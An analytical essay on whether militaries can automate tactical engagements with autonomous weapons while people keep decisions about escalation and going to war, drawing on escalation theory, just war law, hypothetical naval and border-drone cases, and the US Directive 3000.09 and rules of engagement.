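# Automating the fighting while people decide on escalation: can the two be kept apart?

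## The question and the terms it needs

Armed forces use software to detect targets, guide missiles, plan strikes and, in some defensive systems, fire without human approval. Many governments that buy this software also hold that people will keep deciding whether to start, widen or intensify a war. Together these positions make up the separation claim, that militaries can automate tactical and operational decisions while people still make the decisions about escalation. Several governments have explicitly said that people will make those decisions where nuclear weapons are concerned, and President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Whether the claim holds for war in general depends partly on what its terms mean, which a simple case helps to clarify.

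A warship is escorting tankers through a narrow strait. The state on the far shore has threatened to close the strait, but nobody has fired. The crew would have only seconds to respond to an anti-ship missile, so the captain has set the air-defence system to detect, classify and engage incoming objects by itself. A fighter from the far shore turns towards the ship and descends. The system classifies it as an attacker and shoots it down, killing the pilot. This scenario is imaginary, but it resembles the case of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

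Engineers chose how much evidence the software needs before it treats an aircraft as hostile. Naval staff wrote the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and how the military may use force, and those rules allowed the automatic mode. The captain switched that mode on, and a head of government sent the ship. None of them decided to shoot down this aircraft or to begin a war. Whether a war follows now depends partly on people in the other capital, who may not know or care that no human decided to fire.

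### The levels of war

Military doctrine sorts decisions into three levels. The tactical level covers single battles and engagements. The US Marine Corps' manual on campaigning, *MCDP 1-2*, ties it to fighting "at a specific time and place". The operational level covers campaigns, which link engagements together. At the strategic level, national leaders set a war's political aims and overall direction. The US Army introduced the operational level to American doctrine in 1982 to connect tactical actions to the military's strategic objectives, according to *Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020), a Marine Corps staff college paper.

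An older US Army course text, *Levels of War*, assigns the levels largely by unit size. Formations above the corps fight campaigns, and the corps and anything smaller fight battles. By that measure, the shot from the ship is about as tactical as an act can be. The course's *Distinctions Between the Levels of War* adds that nobody can draw a precise line between the levels, which shade into one another.

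LeFever's more basic criticism is that officers stretched a scheme for linking tactics to military objectives to cover how tactics relate to national policy, which it explains badly. In the strait, an engagement involving one vessel and one aircraft and lasting a few seconds is tactical, yet it could start a war. The levels sort decisions by who takes them and how much of the force they move, which is a poor guide to their consequences. The separation claim could therefore mean that machines may take decisions that sit low in the chain of command, or that they may take only decisions whose effects stay at that level. A navy can write the first rule into an order fairly easily, but to write the second it would have to know in advance which engagements will have wider effects.

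### Escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds exist in the minds of the parties, heavier fighting of the same kind may not be an escalation, while a small change may be a major one. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target for what they thought were purely technical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

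Vertical escalation intensifies a conflict, for instance when one side introduces a new type of weapon or attacks a category of target it had spared. Horizontal escalation widens the conflict, as Iraq tried to do in 1991 by firing missiles at Israel, which was not fighting. *Back to the Brink*, a report from the Dutch strategic studies institute HCSS, extends horizontal escalation beyond place to time and domain, so a naval dispute that spreads into cyber attacks also counts. Morgan and colleagues add a political dimension, in which a state enlarges its aims or drops restraints on its conduct. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. The American air raid on Japan in 1942, for example, was arguably both vertical and horizontal.

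How escalation comes about matters more here than its direction. In deliberate escalation, one side knowingly crosses a line. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy, which brought the United States into the war faster than Germany had expected. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the opponent to see the act as escalatory. In 1950, United Nations forces pursued the defeated North Korean army northwards, and China intervened, a possibility American leaders had dismissed. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had triggered the intervention, but later work in Chinese records points to the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south. Accidental escalation starts from something that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August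 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically.

The London case also shows how an accident can lead to deliberate choices within a day. For this reason RAND's researchers distrust the familiar image of an escalation ladder. People don't climb ladders by accident, but states in a crisis can slip into escalation, so the researchers prefer the image of climbers crossing a steep ravine. Each kind of escalation also needs a different remedy. A state can deter an opponent from escalating deliberately. To avoid inadvertent escalation, it has to find out where the other side's thresholds lie and make its own clear. To prevent accidents, it needs training, sound rules of engagement and firm command. These measures can conflict, since a force that is ready enough to deter may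 also be more prone to accidents.

How to classify the shot in the strait depends on why the software fired. If it misclassified a routine patrol as an attack, the escalation is accidental. If it worked exactly as specified, and the captain and the naval staff did want it to engage any aircraft flying that profile, then they intended the general rule but not this application of it. That looks closer to inadvertent escalation, and the deliberate act was the earlier approval of the settings. Automation makes such in-between cases more common because it puts time and distance between the human choice and the shot.

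### Going to war, fighting, and escalating

Lawyers and philosophers of just war divide the rules on armed force into two sets. *Jus ad bellum*, the justice of going to war, covers whether a state may use force. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force against another only in narrow circumstances, chiefly in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. *Jus in bello* covers conduct within a war. Its legal form is international humanitarian law, which requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions to protect civilians. The two judgements are independent, so an aggressor's troops can follow the rules of conduct and a state defending itself can commit war crimes.

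The missile from the ship falls under both sets of rules. A fighter is a military object, so the system correctly distinguished it from a civilian one. But if the fighter was not attacking, the state may have had no right to use force. A weapon can therefore fully comply with the rules on conduct in war and still cause its owner to break the rules on starting one.

Going to war and escalating are also separate decisions. The decision to go to war takes a state from peace into armed conflict, but a state can escalate before that, by mobilising or raising its demands, and many times afterwards. The Charter sets one legal threshold for everyone, whereas escalation thresholds depend on what the parties believe. Different people may also make the two decisions, with a president or cabinet deciding on war and a theatre commander deciding on the next set of targets. Limited force, such as a single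 air strike, falls between peace and war. Some just war theorists treat it separately, as *jus ad vim*, the justice of force short of war. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) draws on principles from both *jus ad vim* and *jus ad bellum* to assess AI in decisions to use force.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that incidents can escalate a crisis, but that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This supports the separation claim, since both governments still have choices to make after an incident. The support is limited, though, because governments can authorise a war that they would never have considered the day before, and a record made up mostly of human-operated weapons may not carry over to automated ones.

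### Machines and the people around them

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. It defines one as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because the system must select the target itself, a homing missile that steers itself to a target an operator has picked counts as semi-autonomous. A decision-support system does not fire weapons. It gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-known example is Israel's use of software to recommend targets in Gaza.

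People describe human control by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is active. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan roughly matches the first position to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and the second to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The captain in the strait is on the loop only while there is time to press the button.

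These positions describe how a force uses a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. New orders could move the operator from one position to the other without any change to the drone. Tan also imagines a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts down individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person selected them.

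In discussions of nuclear weapons, "the loop" has a wider sense. Erskine and Miller (2026) explain in *Computer says, “war”?* that it means people take an active part in AI-assisted decisions and no action starts without them. The term covers both a sailor who approves one missile and a president who approves a war after reading a machine's forecast. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless we know which decision the human is making.

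### Two routes to the decision for war

Erskine and Miller's article introduces a collection on AI and the resort to force, a state's decision to begin using armed force against another. They argue that most of the debate about military AI has dealt with conduct in war and neglected how war begins. They see two ways AI can affect the decision to use force, which they had already outlined in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, their 2024 introduction to a previous collection.

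One route is automated self-defence, in which a state in effect delegates the start of a conflict, in specific circumstances, to a machine that calculates a response and carries it out. The examples given are encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that escalate unintentionally, and automatic replies to cyber attacks. The other route is advice, in which a decision-support system supplies predictions or recommendations. People still make the final decision on whether and when to fight, although the system may displace some of the staff who used to inform them.

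Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable". They cite the spread of such systems in other fields, the pressure on states to match their rivals, and the turn of large technology companies towards military work, but concede that the forecast is speculative. Their evidence for present use is mostly indirect. AI already contributes to intelligence analysis, and contractors have reportedly tested tools that predict an adversary's attacks. This is enough to make both routes worth examining, but it does not establish that more direct use is inevitable.

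The routes challenge the separation claim at different levels of command. In automated self-defence, a tactical system may take an action that turns out to be the first shot of a war. With automated advice, the leader still formally makes the decision, but it is unclear how far the judgement is the leader's own. The two routes can also combine. When the head of government asks what happened in the strait, the first answer may come from the same software that classified the fighter as an attacker.

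### Three meanings of "require"

Critics of the separation claim suspect that a military that automates its tactics will have to automate decisions about escalation too. "Have to" can mean several things.

As a matter of logic, the question is whether a coherent set of orders could let machines choose targets while people make every decision to escalate. One workable design would show that it could. But such a design is hard to write because escalation thresholds depend partly on how the opponent sees an act, so the people who write the orders cannot simply list the acts that count as escalation.

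The causal version of the question is whether automated fighting tends in practice to cause escalation without a human decision, even where the orders forbid it. Answering it requires evidence about incidents, reaction times, exercises and how people behave around machines, because definitions cannot settle it.

The competitive question is whether a state that can keep the two apart, and prefers to, might still give up the attempt because an opponent that delegates more can act faster.

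The answers can differ. A navy may have a consistent order that only the head of government can start a war. One of its ships may still shoot down a fighter, and a battery on the far shore may fire back automatically before either government knows what happened. If the fighting goes on and crews that wait for permission lose their ships more often than crews that don't, the navy may rewrite the order.

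## The argument that fighting can be automated while escalation stays with people

The main argument for the separation claim starts from how armies already work. A government at war does not choose each target. Officers and soldiers do that under orders, and hardly anyone thinks they have thereby taken over the decision to go to war. If a machine makes some of their choices under stricter orders, the government seems to give up nothing more. In steps, the argument runs:

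1. Armed forces already delegate engagements to subordinates, while governments keep the decisions to start, widen or intensify a war.
2. A machine can also be a delegate, and commanders can hold it to tighter limits than a soldier.
3. If a delegate stays within limits that exclude decisions on war, then delegating engagements to it does not hand over those decisions.
4. So armed forces can delegate engagements to machines without handing over decisions on war.

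The conclusion follows, provided that somebody can write limits which really do exclude every decision on war.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, came close to this position in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. He proposed that only people may start a sequence of actions that could kill, but a weapon may then finish it without supervision, within legal, geographic and time limits. His example is an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds its own vehicle within seconds, so requiring a person to approve every strike would take 40 operators. Work was mainly concerned with the law of war and mistaken engagements, but a lawful attack can still widen a war.

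In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) goes further and argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. This is true if control includes every earlier human choice. But people would then also have controlled a weapon that started a war nobody wanted, so the argument doesn't show that decisions about escalation stay with people.

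Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would delegate less. They would give machines some latitude in gathering and sorting intelligence but require immediate human approval to designate or engage a target. They accept that this slows decisions, but think the better judgement is worth the delay. A ship's crew can't accept that delay when a missile is seconds away, and navies have delegated most in missile defence.

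### Mission command and reserved decisions

The argument's first premise rests on two military practices. One is mission command, in which a superior states the purpose of an operation and subordinates choose the means. The current US Army manual defines it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralizes execution", according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. *Mission Command*, a commercial guide to the doctrine from The Lightning Press, explains that decisions are delegated because no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat or could keep up with the number of them.

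Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion to keep the enemy from crossing a river until Friday. The battalion's commander may mine the bridge, shell the approaches or hold the far bank. If the enemy heads for a ford instead, she can move her troops there without asking, because she knows what the order was for.

Reserved decisions, by contrast, stay with a superior however well the subordinate understands the situation. A unit may have scatterable mines or long-range missiles and still need permission from a higher headquarters to use them. Deveraux takes this kind of release authority as his model for autonomous weapons. He would let joint task forces or divisions manage systems that operate deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions release less controversial ones. He warns that keeping the authority at the very top would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon.

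Human armies combine the two practices, which is safer than relying on either alone. The list of reserved acts can stay short because subordinates understand the purpose of their orders and will usually refrain from a permitted act that would defeat it. Engineers can build in a boundary that a drone will not knowingly cross, an assurance no general has about a lieutenant. But the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* includes among its open questions whether a machine can grasp a commander's intent and hold to it as events change. Machines today receive something closer to a detailed task order, the opposite of mission command. The tighter limits in the second premise therefore have to make up for the judgement a human delegate would have supplied.

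### The record since the Cold War

The best evidence for the argument is that armed forces have automated parts of the fighting for decades, and no war is known to have started as a result. CNAS traces the American effort to automate to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic air attack. From the late 1950s, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, directed the air defence of the continental United States. Its computers turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each intruder. The operators then ordered the engagement. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the firing units without a person relaying them. In 1956, the US Navy began work on a smaller counterpart for groups of ships, the Naval Tactical Data System.

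In the 1980s the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot batteries went further, with automatic modes for air and missile raids too large for human operators to handle. As Michael Carey explains in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an Aegis commander chooses beforehand among "doctrines", which set different levels of autonomy for different expected threats, and the system carries out the choice. In an automatic mode, the commander does not approve each interception. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the Navy has mounted on ships since about 1980, can find, track and fire at a missile by itself in the last seconds before impact. These systems are the strongest precedent because the machine does the firing and a person has only chosen the rule.

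Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx have been used in narrow settings, though. They mostly defend against objects flying towards the ship or battery, and operators can take back control when friendly aircraft are near. Shooting down a missile usually kills nobody, and the side that launched it has already attacked. Few of the things such a system can do could escalate a conflict, so its record is weak evidence about whether written limits would restrain a machine that had many ways to escalate one.

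Weapons that wait or search for targets are a better test, but there is little record of their use. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the United States fielded in 1979, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them. It ignored surface ships, no civilians travelled at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. A version of the Tomahawk missile could search for a ship that had moved since launch, but the Navy never used it in combat and later retired it. LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon meant to hunt missile launchers, could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but defence officials never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially on longer missions or over larger areas.

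Work writes that autonomous functions have served safely and reliably in combat for eight decades. Most of that experience comes from homing weapons that people had aimed at a particular target or group, beginning with an acoustic torpedo in 1943. The defensive systems have not always been safe, as when a Patriot battery killed an American pilot by mistake in 2003. The history shows that commanders can confine a machine to a small task and that officials will sometimes cancel a weapon they can't confine. It gives much less support for sending machines to look for targets near a hostile army during a crisis.

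### A simple formal version

The argument establishes that a machine will never escalate if two conditions hold. First, people must reserve for themselves every act that escalates. Second, the machine's policy, the rule that picks its act in each situation, must never pick a reserved act.

So the separation claim contains no contradiction. But everything now depends on *E* lying wholly inside *R*, and this is hard to guarantee.

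One difficulty is that *E* changes with the situation. Firing a missile at an armoured vehicle may be routine in the third week of a war but an escalation on a quiet border. People who fix *R* in advance must therefore reserve every act that would escalate in any situation the machine might meet. For a machine near a hostile army, that could mean reserving almost every use of force, which would leave it with nothing useful to do.

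Another difficulty is that machines apply rules to sensor data. "Never fire on a crewed aircraft" becomes, in code, a rule against firing on objects that the software rates as probably crewed. If the software rates a crewed aircraft as uncrewed, the machine can fire on it while following the rule as coded, even though that decision was reserved for people.

Ten strikes may each be permissible but together may amount to an offensive. A list of individual reserved acts would miss this, so *R* also has to cover sequences of acts and the combined acts of several machines.

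### A drone squadron on a disputed border

Imagine two states that dispute a valley, with a ceasefire line along its river. The western state holds the west bank and has lost outposts to night raids by armoured vehicles. Its army wants six drones, each with one missile, to stop the raids even when jamming cuts the radio link. Its orders might look like this:

| Limit | What the drones may do without asking | What stays reserved, and for whom |
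|---|---|---|
| Area | Fire inside a marked box on the west bank that ends 2 km short of the river | Theatre commander: moving the box on the west bank. Head of government: any flight or shot across the river |
| Target type | Attack tracked armoured vehicles | Theatre commander: wheeled vehicles and people on foot. Head of government: crewed aircraft, headquarters, air defences and missile units |
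| Time | Operate from 22:00 to 04:00 on one night | Brigade commander: opening the box for another night |
| Number of shots | Fire six missiles, one from each drone | Brigade commander: rearming the drones |
| Response to attack | Return to base | Head of government: any retaliation across the river |

The orders draw on real proposals. Deveraux wants staffs to work through a checklist that includes flight paths, engagement areas and how long a system may operate without human contact. He also suggests forces could bar attacks on wheeled vehicles because they look like civilian ones. Carey proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells on a map, set a ceiling on autonomy in each cell and put a time limit on that permission. Technicians would load the boundaries before launch. The drones would then enforce them without a radio link, using an onboard clock and inertial navigation,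 which works out position from the aircraft's own movements. The 2 km margin allows for drift in the inertial navigation. When the time runs out, the drones switch to their most restrictive mode. Each drone carries only one missile, so the cap on shots needs no software.

On the first night three armoured vehicles cross the river, and the drones destroy them inside the permitted area, without breaking any of their limits. But the western army drew that area on its own map, and the eastern state also claims the west bank. Its leaders see that a neighbour has used a new weapon to kill their soldiers on what they regard as their own soil.

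The cap on shots has a similar flaw. If nobody has died along the river for a year, the first missile escalates the dispute far more than the sixth. The army could reserve the first lethal shot for the head of government, but then the drones would be useless on nights when communications are jammed, which is when the army wanted to use them. The brigade commander who opens the box each evening formally decides only the timing, but in practice he decides whether the ceasefire can end that night.

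### Clausewitz and the strategic corporal

The oldest objection to the separation claim is that no act in war is purely military. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and war theorist, held that war continues politics by other means. If so, every engagement serves a political purpose, and there is no purely military part of the fighting to give to machines. Clausewitz himself thought that politics shapes the plan of a war, of a campaign and often even of a battle, but does not decide where an army posts its sentries or sends its patrols. His view leaves room to delegate such low-level tasks, but it does not settle which tasks count as low-level, and patrols on a disputed border can be highly political.

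Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, uses Clausewitz to argue against automating tactics. The OODA loop is a fighter pilot's model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act. Johnson stresses that force and politics keep reshaping each other, and that an enemy reacts unpredictably. Tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects", he writes, so confining AI to tactical tasks will do little to limit its effects on strategy.

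In *The Strategic Corporal*, Krulak (1999), then commandant of the US Marine Corps, argued that a single Marine's actions could affect the operational and strategic levels as well as the immediate fight. In his fictional example, Corporal Hernandez's squad guards a checkpoint in an African city during a famine. A militia drives its trucks up to the barricade, waving automatic weapons, while a crowd throws rocks and a petrol bomb. Hernandez judges that a gunfight would probably kill civilians and endanger the relief mission. He radios a neighbouring unit about a helicopter that has just crashed, waits for reinforcements and lets a local mediator calm the crowd, and the militia withdraws.

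The squad's rules of engagement treated anyone seen with an automatic weapon as hostile, so Hernandez had permission to shoot. In the notation above, the disastrous act lay in *A* \ *R*, and his judgement kept him from it. Nothing would have stopped a machine that only checked its limits. Krulak's remedy of giving junior leaders more training, better examples and more freedom has no obvious equivalent for software.

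Johnson's "invariably" is too strong, however. The Modern War Institute's *Krulak Revisited* reports research by an American colonel, Thomas Feltey, on four of the worst crimes by American soldiers, among them the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Feltey found that only Abu Ghraib had a significant strategic effect. If every small act affected the whole war, no government could have controlled an army of humans either. But these cases come from wars the United States had already entered, against much weaker opponents, so they provide little evidence about the first shot between two well-armed states.

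### Human soldiers and identical machines

Defenders of the separation can reply that both objections also apply to human soldiers. Corporals have always been able to cause political trouble, and governments delegate to them anyway. Machines might even cause less trouble. An analysis that CNAS cites found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes. Work also blames the Vincennes shootdown on an overloaded crew and thinks better automation might have prevented it.

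For a single machine, this is a good reply. Opponents of automated engagements have to show that machines handle the danger worse than people do, not just that small acts have large effects. Machines probably do handle it worse in situations like the one at the checkpoint, where the rules permit too much, but they may well handle it better than people in missile defence.

The reply is weaker when many identical machines share a fault. Suppose a hundred border posts see the same odd event, such as a release of weather balloons, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for an attack and firing. On average one post fires, whether people or machines are on duty. If the posts make their mistakes independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fires, but only about one chance in 300 that five or more do. If they all run the same software and respond identically, there is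 a 99 per cent chance that none fires and a 1 per cent chance that all hundred do.

Identical machines would thus cause fewer incidents but much worse ones. A government can apologise for one stray shot, but a hundred fired at the same moment look like an order from the capital, and the other side may respond before anyone can explain. Rare, large failures are the greater danger for a government that fears war more than skirmishes.

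Real forces fall somewhere between the two cases. Soldiers share training, orders and false alarms, so their mistakes are not independent. Machines at different posts receive different sensor data, so they won't all fail together. Engineers who find a fault can also correct it in every copy of the software, which nobody can do with soldiers.

People have to find the fault first, though. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, warns that serious errors can go unnoticed once machines take over human work, but describes the earlier research it draws on as inconclusive. An enemy who finds the fault first could trigger it deliberately. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that people make their most consequential judgements early, when they set a system's parameters and decide what risks are acceptable. That may be right, but it means that one bad setting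 reaches every machine.

Forces could reduce the danger by running different software at different posts, or by limiting the total number of shots along the border. A cap of six missiles per squadron would still let twenty squadrons fire 120. But a shared cap works only if the squadrons can communicate or the army rations missiles beforehand, and rationing may leave a post defenceless against a real attack.

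### Five conditions

The argument therefore holds only conditionally. A government that automates engagements keeps control of escalation if:

1. The limits cover the acts that matter. People have to reserve the acts that the opponent would treat as escalation, in terms that sensors can apply, and allow for the combined effect of many permitted acts. In the valley, the area limit failed because it followed only one side's map.

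2. People have time to intervene. The head of government may have the sole right to order retaliation across the river. That right is worth little if automated weapons on both banks have already fired everything they carry before anyone wakes her.

3. The opponent reads machine acts as intended. Leaders in the eastern capital need to tell a drone following a standing order from the start of an offensive, and a malfunction from both.

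4. The people who decide form their own judgement. A head of government who relies on software for her facts and options may make the decision only formally. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, describes the capacity to decide and act as something that people and AI come to share when they work together.

5. The limits last. An officer can change the box, the hours and the list of targets in minutes. After the army loses another outpost, the brigade commander will ask for a larger box, and after the next one he will ask for permission to fire across the river. He will have a good military reason each time.

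## How United States rules divide the decisions

In the United States, several documents each govern some of the decisions, from how a weapon's software is designed to whether the country goes to war. No single rule lets machines do the fighting and reserves escalation for people. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, approval and use of weapons with autonomous functions. The standing rules of engagement, issued as an instruction by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out when American forces may fire. Their published version dates from 2005. Nuclear weapons have separate rules, and the Constitution and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 divide the decision to go to war between the president and Congress.

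| Who decides | What they decide | Main document | What the text contains on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and testers | The weapon's settings, and when it must stop or ask | Directive 3000.09 | Nothing |
| Operator | Whether to activate the weapon and whether to stop it | Directive 3000.09 and the rules of engagement | Nothing in the directive; the rules of engagement call for de-escalation when time permits |
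| Unit commander | Whether someone is attacking or about to attack, and how to respond | Standing rules of engagement | The same call for de-escalation, and limits on the size of the response |
| Theatre commander | Which weapons and rules to use in a region | Both | No general test for escalation |
| Secretary of Defense and senior officials | Which types of weapon to approve, and which measures commanders may take | Both | Not among the criteria for approving a weapon |
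| President | Major operations and any use of nuclear weapons | The Constitution and nuclear policy | Nuclear use reserved; no general rule |
| Congress | Whether to declare or authorise war, and what to fund | The Constitution and the War Powers Resolution | The president must report a large increase in combat forces in a foreign country |

### What the directive requires of a weapon

The directive's central rule requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. One argument for leaving it open is that a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts tanks need different kinds of supervision.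 A single standard would probably be too strict for the gun or too loose for the drone.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, so human judgment does not have to mean human approval of each shot. But a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) claimed that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't contain that phrase, and its definition of an autonomous weapon describes a system with no human in the loop in the usual sense. The official also said a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That comes close to the separation claim, but the official did not explain which decisions are critical.

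The limits on time and place are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The drone squadron in the disputed valley, with its marked box and hours of operation, would meet this test. A squadron ordered to hunt across a whole province for a month might also meet it, if the commander intended that and the drones reliably obeyed, because the directive sets no maximum period or area.

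Most of the other requirements are meant to make weapons work as intended. Developers must test them under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, protect them from tampering, and give operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. The aim is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The department accepts some risk of these because any weapon that fires carries some.

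These rules help prevent accidental escalation, such as a battery shooting down an airliner. They do much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a force hits what it meant to hit and the opponent reacts more strongly than expected. The western army's drones did what their commander intended when they destroyed three armoured vehicles on the disputed bank, so under the directive the strike was neither an unintended engagement nor a failure.

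### Who approves a weapon, and which weapons escape review

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before a force fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The officials check that the weapon allows for human judgment, stays within its limits, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a legal review.

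The reviewers' list includes nothing about how an opponent would see the weapon's use. They could still raise the question, and they are well placed to, since the working group that supports them includes the Joint Staff's directorate for strategy, plans and policy. But they approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before a commander takes it into a particular crisis. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Moving a drone from an open war to a tense border might count as a new environment, but the surrounding provisions deal with whether the weapon will still work properly, so the drafters seem to have had terrain and jamming in mind more than politics.

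Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator has selected the target or a specific group of targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
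- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of jamming.

The other requirements, including testing and human judgment, still apply to them. "Operator-supervised" means a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The air-defence system on the ship in the strait would probably qualify. But the directive takes its definition of materiel from a separate military dictionary and doesn't specify whether a fighter jet with a pilot inside counts as materiel.

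The exemption for uncrewed vessels is broader in one respect than the one for crewed ships, because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. An uncrewed patrol boat could carry a supervised weapon to protect itself without needing a senior official's review under this procedure. Two such boats meeting at sea would resemble the encounter between autonomous vehicles that worries Erskine and Miller.

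Under the directive, theatre commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would have required review unless the senior officials approve. In cases of urgent military need, however, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Requests for a waiver are most likely during a war or a crisis, when misjudging the opponent's reaction would also do the most harm.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, which had existed since 2012. Few weapons may have needed review, or the reviews may have been secret. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive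 "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", so any restraint it provides comes from its procedures and the people who run them.

### A line by weapon and target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, what kind of target it is, whether an operator supervises and whether the purpose is defence. It does not sort them by level of war or by the likely consequences of a shot. A short-range drone that hunts enemy tanks for a battalion therefore needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, even in the third year of a war. A ship's supervised defences are exempt from that approval, even when the ship is sailing past a hostile coast in peacetime and its first shot could start a war.

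The exemption makes sense because defensive systems have little time to respond and mostly fire at things that are already attacking. But in an automatic mode, the software determines what counts as an attack. The exemption is safest when the software can reliably identify an attack, as with a missile skimming the sea towards the ship, and least safe when it is unclear whether an aircraft is attacking.

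The directive's scope also leaves gaps. It does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an automatic reply to a cyber attack, which is Erskine and Miller's other example of a machine starting a conflict. It excludes mines, which would seem to include a modern version of CAPTOR, even though that weapon chose its own targets. It also excludes unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that strays over a border, and systems that are not weapons, including most software that advises commanders and leaders. Other policies cover some of these, but the best-known American rule on military autonomy leaves out many of the ways a machine could influence a decision to go to war.

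### When American forces may shoot

The directive requires everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement. The standing rules apply until a mission receives more specific ones. Much of the instruction containing the standing rules is secret, including details of which authority can approve which measures, but the basic scheme is public.

A unit commander has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has undertaken to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate, and commanders at any level may judge whether force is imminent based on everything they know at the time.

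Under United States rules, the captain in the strait needs no permission from Washington to fire first at a fighter that appears about to attack. There is good reason for this, since a ship that has to ask may sink while it waits. But it qualifies the first premise of the argument for separation, that governments keep the decisions to start a war. The American government reserves the decision to go on the offensive, but it lets every ship's captain make a defensive decision that could lead to war. The captain can pass part of that decision to software by switching on an automatic mode. The software then tests for hostile intent using set values for speed, height and course. A captain who remembers that pilots on this coast have flown the same threatening pass every afternoon for a week can hold fire, but the software can do so only if somebody has given it that information and a rule for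 using it.

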